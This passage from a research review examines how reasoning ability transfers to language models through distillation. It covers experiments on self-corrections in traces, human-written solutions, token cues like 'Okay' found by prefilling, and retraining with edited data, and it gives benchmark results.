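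Results from Kang and colleagues seem to count against the importance of real corrections. They examined eight reasoning models and marked each place where a trace arrives at a possible final answer. Over 90% of the passages between one answer and the next left the answer unchanged, and the share that turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly below 2%. They then built five training sets from Qwen3-8B traces for the same 6,000 problems, in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the traces contained such a correction. The proportion of traces with corrections made almost no difference to the trained models' scores. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 26.9% with none and 26.6% with all, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 44.1% in both cases, and neither became better at correcting a wrong answer.

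Yet more re-examination did help in another experiment, in which Kang and colleagues cut traces off after the first, second or later possible answer, up to the sixth, and kept the total training text at 28 million tokens. Students trained on the longest versions scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Nearly all of that gain, 3.75 points, came from getting the first answer right more often. The researchers suggest that longer traces show the student several ways to approach a problem, which helps it choose a better one at the start.

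These experiments don't include staged corrections, because all the traces came from reasoning models that did not know the answer. They also leave out corrections made before the first possible answer, when a model working on a hard problem does most of its searching. But they undermine the idea that students learn from traces to notice a wrong final answer, because that skill barely improved even with thousands of real examples of it.

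### Solutions written by people

Human solutions might be expected to teach what prompted ones do not, because people can explore. Du and colleagues asked former contest competitors, now students, professors and engineers, to solve the same 50 problems and record their thinking in detail, without copying the style of reasoning models. They then revised the solutions three times. The second version marks its phases with headings such as "But wait..." and "Let's try another approach". The third adds a section on special cases, as a teacher might suggest to a stuck pupil. The fourth puts the steps in the order someone might discover them. Finally, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct edited the fourth version, using the two prompts for inserting self-checks that had already failed on prompted solutions.

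| Training set (50 solutions) | Average tokens | pass@1 | maj@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, detailed thinking | 2,679 | 5.51% | 15.23% |
| Version 2, marked phases | 2,840 | 5.04% | 13.28% |
| Version 3, special cases | 3,088 | 3.88% | 10.94% |
| Version 4, order of discovery | 3,171 | 4.47% | 13.28% |
| Version 4, edited with instructions | 2,591 | 7.82% | 17.97% |
| Version 4, edited with QwQ traces as templates | 1,367 | 10.03% | 15.62% |
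| QwQ traces | 3,444 | 19.29% | 33.59% |

Human solutions of nearly the same length as QwQ's traces taught far less. On single attempts, students trained on them did worse than students trained on prompted solutions, which scored 11% to 12%. Rearranging the steps in order of discovery brought no clear gain. This is the most direct test of the order explanation, but the volunteers only put finished solutions into a plausible order, and requiring a "But wait..." heading in every solution is close to staging a mistake. Nobody recorded a person thinking aloud on a problem for the first time. Gandhi and colleagues succeeded with web pages that already contained backtracking and were reworked by a model, which suggests that real searching by people can be useful, at least when reinforcement learning follows.

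Du and colleagues offer a different explanation. Several people wrote the solutions in different styles, and 50 examples may be too few for a student to learn what those styles have in common. Text from a single model is much more uniform. The scores give this explanation some support. The student trained on version 1 solved 39 problems by majority vote, but its low pass@1 means that at most 36% of its attempts at those problems were right. For the student trained on solutions from the instruction-only prompt, the same calculation gives a limit of 83%. The student trained on human solutions was therefore inconsistent, as might be expected if mixed styles were the cause.

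The result of version 2 fits this explanation less well, because its headings should have made the solutions more alike but the score went down. The explanation remains a suggestion, partly because nobody did the obvious check of training a student on one volunteer's solutions.

Chandra and colleagues tested a related idea, that human text is too different from what the student would write. Gemma-2-9B reached 30% on MATH after training on the solutions that come with the problems and 34% after training on correct solutions by a larger Gemma model. It reached 37% after training on the larger model's paraphrases of the human solutions, which added nothing to them. The student also assigned the paraphrases slightly higher probability. Du and colleagues' edits seem to show the same effect. The edit with QwQ traces as templates cut the solutions to less than half their length, close to that of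 prompted solutions, so the editor must have replaced much of the human text with its own. The student trained on these edits also scored close to students trained on prompted solutions.

### Which explanation fits the results

Familiar style can explain why human solutions do worse than prompted ones, but not why prompted ones do worse than QwQ's traces. The prompted solutions come from a model with the same base as the student, so they should be the most familiar of all. Uniform style can't explain that second gap either, for the same reason. Removing correct answers, reasoning phrases, or difficult or varied problems from QwQ's traces does little harm.

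The explanation that best fits the evidence is that students learn how a long trace develops, with each step responding to the results of earlier ones, including failures. This explains why shuffled or foreign steps do damage, why results got worse when Luo and colleagues removed wrong approaches, why solutions with the exploration cut out are weak training data, and why long traces have an advantage on AIME. It also fits the failure of inserted self-checks, which don't respond to anything earlier in the trace. The effect of length is hard to separate from this, since a trace that keeps responding to its own results is bound to be long. Style is also needed to explain the results with human solutions, some of which presumably contained real exploration.

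All of this evidence comes from altering reasoning traces or human solutions. Nobody has run the same kind of test on prompted solutions, though it would take few resources. Someone could search Du and colleagues' unfiltered outputs by hand for 50 solutions in which Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct made a mistake, found it through its own calculation and recovered, then pick 50 of similar length that went directly to the answer, and fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B on each set. Fifty should be enough, since 20 traces from QwQ were. If the model trained on the solutions with real corrections did much better, prompted data would mainly need a better filter. If both models did equally badly, a few recoveries would not be enough, and the teacher would have to keep searching over thousands of tokens.

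A second experiment would separate style from structure by having Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct restate each QwQ trace in its own words, one step at a time, without dropping any steps. If a student still learned to reason from the restated traces, the non-reasoning model's prose would be good enough to teach reasoning, and it would fail as a teacher because of how it decides what to try next.

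## Models that have already seen reasoning traces in training

Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so it can only draw out behaviour that training has made possible. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, whose prompted solutions taught so little, before QwQ or R1, so its training data can have included few reasoning traces, if any. Developers have since added such traces to training data on purpose, so a newer model might respond quite differently to the same prompts.

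### What earlier base models could already do

Base models did some checking and correcting before they had reasoning traces to learn from. Yeo and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, and counted how often its responses used "wait", "recheck", "alternatively", "retry" and "however". The model already used "recheck" before this training. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 52.0% to 77.4% without making such words noticeably more frequent. Yeo and colleagues suspect that the model was too small to develop the behaviour quickly, or that its training data had too many short worked solutions. They still call reasoning a latent capability of base models.

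Chen and colleagues counted words of verification ("double check"), reflection ("wait") and correction ("revise") in responses to AIME 2024 from Qwen2.5-32B, the base model that Du and colleagues used as their student. The ratio was about 0.1 before reinforcement learning and rose during it, while accuracy increased from 2.08% to 37.08%.

The starting count is weak evidence of reasoning. The lists include "however" and "correct", which are common in ordinary solutions. The prompt that Chen and colleagues recommend for this kind of training also includes an instruction to use "wait" and "double check", so if they used it here, the model may have copied the words. The one sample they print from the untrained model wrongly states that −1 is not a root of $x^3 + ax^2 + ax + 1$. Substituting −1 gives 0 for every value of $a$, but the sample doesn't include this check.

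The gain in accuracy is better evidence. After training on 90,000 problems with known answers and no text from a reasoning model, Qwen2.5-32B solved more than a third of AIME problems. It was therefore capable of the component skills, although Du and colleagues' prompts did not elicit them from the instruction-tuned version.

Two studies of models' internal activations suggest what the prompts may have lacked. Both use *steering vectors*, directions that researchers add to a model's activations as it writes to push it toward some behaviour. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) computed a vector for backtracking from a base model's activations. Adding this vector made the reasoning model backtrack but did not have that effect on the base model. The base model seems to represent something related to backtracking without acting on it.

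*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes a hybrid in which the base model writes every token. Each type of reasoning behaviour has its own vector, and a reasoning model's activations determine when to apply it. The hybrid is meant to test whether reasoning training mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, as the title claims. The researchers fitted the vectors to predict the reasoning model's next token at places where the two models disagreed, so the vectors may carry some of what the reasoning model learned. This may be why they work in a base model when the simpler backtracking vector does not. If base models don't know when to use their reasoning skills, that would also help explain why self-checks that an editor inserts at arbitrary points teach so little.

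### Fixing the first two tokens

Some newer base models need far less help. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) mainly study Olmo-3-7B, a 7-billion-weight base model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes the model's training data. They had it attempt each MATH-500 problem four times and sorted the responses by how they began. Most began with a full stop, which completed the last sentence of the prompt.

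| How the response begins | Share of responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop, then a blank line | 29% | 71.6% |
| Full stop, then a single new line | 56% | 24.8% |
| Anything else | 15% | 45.6% |

After the blank line, 95% of responses continued with "Okay" and usually worked through the problem at length. After a single new line, the most common continuation was "Answer", often followed by a guess. The model's overall score is 41.5%, the weighted average of the three accuracies. If the opening causes the difference in accuracy, the model would score much higher by always beginning with the blank line. But it might begin that way more often on problems that are easier for it.

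To test this, Wang and colleagues supplied the opening themselves and let the model write the rest, a technique called *prefilling*. They call an opening that changes the model's behaviour a *token cue*. They looked for good cues without using any answer key:

1. They found the 20 openings of one or two tokens that the model was most likely to write, averaged over 100 MATH training problems.
2. For each opening, they sampled 16 responses to each of 30 training problems and recorded the final answers.
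3. They chose the opening after which the answers to the same problem agreed most.

They measured agreement by entropy. If a fraction $\hat p_c(a \mid x)$ of the responses to problem $x$ give answer $a$ after opening $c$, the chosen cue is

$$c^* = \arg\min_{c}\ \frac{1}{30}\sum_{x} \Big[-\sum_a \hat p_c(a \mid x)\log_2 \hat p_c(a \mid x)\Big].$$

Sixteen identical answers give an entropy of 0 bits, an even split between two answers gives 1 bit, and 16 different answers give 4 bits. The method assumes that a model's answers agree more often when they are right, which is usually but not always true. The opening "Problem", placed after a single new line, had the fifth-lowest entropy of the 20 openings for Olmo-3-7B, but only 6.3% of the responses after it were correct. The search selected a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", which came within 1.1 points of the best of 500 openings that the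 researchers later scored against the answers.

The table compares the base models without their cues, with them, and after reinforcement learning. The cue for Qwen3-14B is "Alright" followed by a comma. AMC 23 has 40 competition problems that are easier than AIME's, and HumanEval has 164 programming tasks. Scores are pass@1 percentages.

| Test | Olmo-3-7B, no cue | Olmo-3-7B, cue | Olmo-3-7B, RL | Qwen3-14B, no cue | Qwen3-14B, cue | Qwen3-14B, RL |
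|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| AMC 23 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 46.1 | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| HumanEval | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |

A two-token cue improved each model's score on MATH-500 as much as reinforcement learning did. On AIME 2024, the cue gave Olmo-3-7B only about half the gain from reinforcement learning. Qwen3-14B gained as much from its cue as from reinforcement learning on AIME too, but the researchers had trained that model themselves in a short run of 300 updates on MATH problems.

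Reinforcement learning seems to have worked largely by changing how responses begin. In a run on MATH problems, it raised the probability of Olmo-3-7B's cue from 0.14 to 0.65 and changed predictions for later tokens much less. The base model solved 77.7% of MATH-500 when it continued openings written by the trained model. The trained model solved 43.7% when it continued the base model's openings, hardly more than the base model alone.

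The cue mostly makes good responses more frequent. Olmo-3-7B solved 94.0% of MATH-500 problems at least once in 16 attempts without it and 95.4% with it. Responses that began with the blank line were 29% of all uncued responses but 50% of the correct ones, so rejection sampling with only an answer check would have raised their share by 21 points. Filtering can do little for a rare behaviour, but deliberate reasoning is common enough in a model like Olmo-3-7B that an ordinary filter would collect many examples of it.

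### Longer output does not explain the gain

The cue also lengthened Olmo-3-7B's responses, from an average of 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but the added length probably doesn't explain the higher accuracy. Some other openings produced responses about twice as long as those with the cue, and the model still scored lower than it did with no cue. Ten random openings all lengthened the responses, but accuracy with them ranged from 27.0% to 47.1%, compared with 41.5% with no cue and 76.9% with the cue.

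Wang and colleagues also cut off every response at the same number of tokens and graded what remained. The cued responses scored higher at every limit from 1,000 tokens up. Majority voting needed nine uncued attempts, and 6.7 times as many tokens, to match a single cued response.

The cue also did better than an explicit request for care. The researchers used an automatic method, which had access to the correct answers, to search for the best text to place at the start of the response. For Olmo-3-7B it found a short sentence proposing to analyse the problem carefully, which scored 67.0% on MATH-500. For Qwen3-14B it found a 64-token description of thorough, methodical work, which scored 79.3%. Both scores were lower than the cue's. The researchers ran this search only once per model, but the result resembles the one for Du and colleagues' instructions. Describing good reasoning was less effective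 than starting the kind of text in which the model had learned to reason.

Cued responses typically contain the outward signs of a reasoning trace. Checking phrases occur in 97% of them, and phrases such as "wait" or "hold on" in 99%. These are again word counts, so they don't show that the checks are useful. In one sample, the model has to compute $\lceil 3.6^2 \rceil - \lceil 3.6 \rceil^2$. It correctly finds 13 − 16 = −3 before double-checking it. All four uncued attempts at that problem were wrong.

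### Editing the training data

"Okay" has no obvious connection with mathematics, so Wang and colleagues looked in the training data for an explanation of its effect. *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's report on the model, describes a late training stage, called *mid-training*, on 100 billion tokens of selected text. Nine sources of synthetic reasoning make up about 8.3 billion of these tokens. They include traces from QwQ and Google's Gemini, and traces that Ai2 generated with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Ai2 included them to prepare the model for later training in reasoning. "Okay" is the first word of 83% of the reasoning traces in a 10-billion-token version of this mix.

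This correlation could be a coincidence, so the researchers changed the data and retrained the model from the same starting point. In one version they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the 10-billion-token mix. In another they also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," in a collection of short questions and answers, so that "okay" introduced a question. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 for each opening, which followed a full stop and a blank line.

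| Opening | Original data | "Okay" becomes "chicken" | "Okay" also introduces questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |
| "Hmm" | 30.4% | 37.5% | 40.2% |

With the original data, a model that had to begin with "Chicken" invented a problem about chicken nuggets. After the replacement, it wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the problem it had been given. In other contexts, it still used the word to mean a bird or a food. The scores are low because the model saw a tenth of the usual mid-training data. When the researchers repeated the replacement with all 100 billion tokens, "Chicken" reached 76.9%, compared with 18.2% for the unedited model at the same stage.

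An instruction can get its effect in the same way. When the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the data, accuracy with the instruction "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6.4% to 16.5%. Accuracy with "Think step by step" was 14.9%. A prompt that asks for reasoning may therefore work partly because similar words came before reasoning in the training data, and much less because the model understands the request.

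The results for "Okay" are harder to explain. Removing the word from mid-training did not weaken it as a cue, and only attaching it to questions did. This is probably because "Okay" already raised accuracy at the end of pre-training, before the model reached the nine synthetic sources, and its advantage then grew during mid-training. The results for "Hmm" also suggest this, because it opened only 13 of about 149,000 traces but worked as well as "Okay". After pre-training alone, the model tended to continue "Hmm" with text expressing uncertainty. People often write such words when they think aloud, so the model may have learned part of the association from ordinary text.

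All of the edited mixes include reasoning traces, so the experiment shows how a word becomes associated with reasoning but not how much of the reasoning the traces taught. Wang and colleagues came closest to measuring this with SmolLM3-3B, a smaller model whose last training stage normally includes 0.55% reasoning traces. They raised the share eighteenfold, to 10%, and kept the total amount of text the same. Accuracy rose only moderately, from 19.3% to 25.1% with "Okay" and from 5.4% to 9.5% with no cue.

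### Older models respond weakly

If cues depend on reasoning traces in the training data, they should do little for models trained before such traces existed. Wang and colleagues tested two older base models, and neither gained much.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 63.3% on MATH-500 with no cue. The best openings added 2 or 3 points, and the cue from Olmo-3-7B lowered the score by 3 points. With four worked examples in the prompt, the same cue lowered it by 12 points. Llama-3.1-8B usually gave no answer unless its prompt contained worked examples. With them it scored 18.7%, and every cue tested lowered that score.

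These tests don't include Qwen2.5-32B or its instruction-tuned version, so they are only indirect evidence about Du and colleagues' teacher. Wang and colleagues suggest that the differences between models could reflect the reasoning data in their training, but two older models are too few to establish that, and other explanations are possible. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already writes full solutions, so a cue has less to correct, and the researchers limited its responses to 3,072 tokens because of its short context. Llama-3.1-8B may just be weak at mathematics.

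Cues for newer models don't always bring out a reasoning model's style either. The best cue for Qwen3-4B, "To determine", raised the base model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 54.9% to 71.5%, but Qwen3-4B's responses to this cue still contained no backtracking phrases after reinforcement learning. The cue seems to bring out an ordinary, well-organized solution, the kind of text that taught Du and colleagues' student so little.

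### Whether such a model could teach another

Wang and colleagues steer base models as they answer, then score the answers. They do not train a different model on the responses, and prompted data are useful only if such training works. In their closest experiment to this, they applied reinforcement learning to Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B with the cue already in place. Both models started at a much higher accuracy than usual, and the training then added little.

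They also tested cues on models that had finished their training. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct had little room to improve on MATH-500, where cues raised its score from 92.1% to 93.7%. Qwen3 is the more interesting case because it can answer with its long reasoning switched on or off.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning off, with "Okay" | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.2% | 91.7% | 95.8% |
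| Qwen3-14B | 87.3% | 93.5% | 96.8% |

With reasoning off, these models resemble the non-reasoning teachers in earlier sections. But adding a one-word cue after a blank line closed about two thirds of the gap to full reasoning and roughly doubled the length of their responses. No prompt had nearly this effect on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. However, Alibaba had already trained Qwen3 to reason, so the cue reactivated behavior the model had learned in training.

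No published study seems to have fine-tuned a student on solutions drawn out in this way. Adhinarta and colleagues come close, using Qwen3 models as teachers with the reasoning mode on or off, but each model teaches itself. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu and colleagues trained other models on solutions from Qwen3-4B with its reasoning off. They did not use a cue, so their result doesn't show how much closer a cue would bring the solutions to Qwen3-4B's full traces.

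A student from the same family as the teacher would be a poor test, because it might learn only to begin its responses with the cue. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this effect by changing a single weight matrix in each of two base models so that the model would write its cue by itself with a probability of about 95%. The edited models were nearly as accurate as the prefilled models, although they had seen no new solutions. Fine-tuning Olmo-3-7B on its own cued responses could have the same effect, so an improvement would not show whether the solutions teach reasoning.

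Qwen2.5-32B would be a better student, since it has probably read few traces. The cued base model Olmo-3-32B would be a natural teacher because it has as many weights as Du and colleagues' teacher and scored 42.8% on AIME 2024. It could attempt Du and colleagues' 50 problems, and the researchers could fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B on the correct solutions. The teacher's accuracy would set a much higher limit than with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was right in fewer than 10% of its attempts on a set that includes those AIME problems. If cued solutions contain the searching that makes QwQ's traces useful, as few as 20 solutions might be enough.

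### Indirect distillation

Even if the student learned to reason, much of what it learned would have come from reasoning models. Ai2 trained Olmo on traces that QwQ wrote, and Olmo would then write solutions for the student. This is *indirect distillation*, in which the student is never trained on a reasoning model's text but learns from a teacher that was.

Indirect distillation removes the main advantage of prompted data, which is that it doesn't depend on reasoning models. It would also make a successful experiment hard to interpret, because the gains could come from the prompting or from reasoning traces in the teacher's own training data.

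Indirect exposure may be accidental. DeepSeek states in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it trained R1's base model only on web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. But it found many answers written by OpenAI's models on some of those pages, and acknowledges that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. OpenAI hides o1's full chain of thought, so most of these answers were probably ordinary solutions. Later collections of web text are more likely to contain complete traces. For Olmo's mid-training, Ai2 collected scientific and educational pages between September 2024 and June 2025, when Alibaba and DeepSeek released QwQ-32B-Preview and R1.

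The origin of synthetic text can also have legal consequences. Ai2 wanted to use an existing collection of rewritten mathematical web pages, but Meta's Llama models had produced it and it came with licence restrictions, so Ai2 had Qwen3 rewrite the pages instead. Filtering for correct answers or checking for reasoning phrases would not reveal where the text came from, so a developer who wants independent data has to know what the teacher model was trained on.

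It is still unclear how much the reasoning traces help a model like Olmo, because the cue "Okay" already helped at the end of pre-training, before mid-training. A direct test would repeat Olmo's mid-training with the nine synthetic reasoning sources replaced by other text, give the resulting model the same cue, and fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B on what it writes. If Qwen still improved as it does when trained on QwQ traces, the reasoning would have come from ordinary text, apart from any traces already in the web pages.
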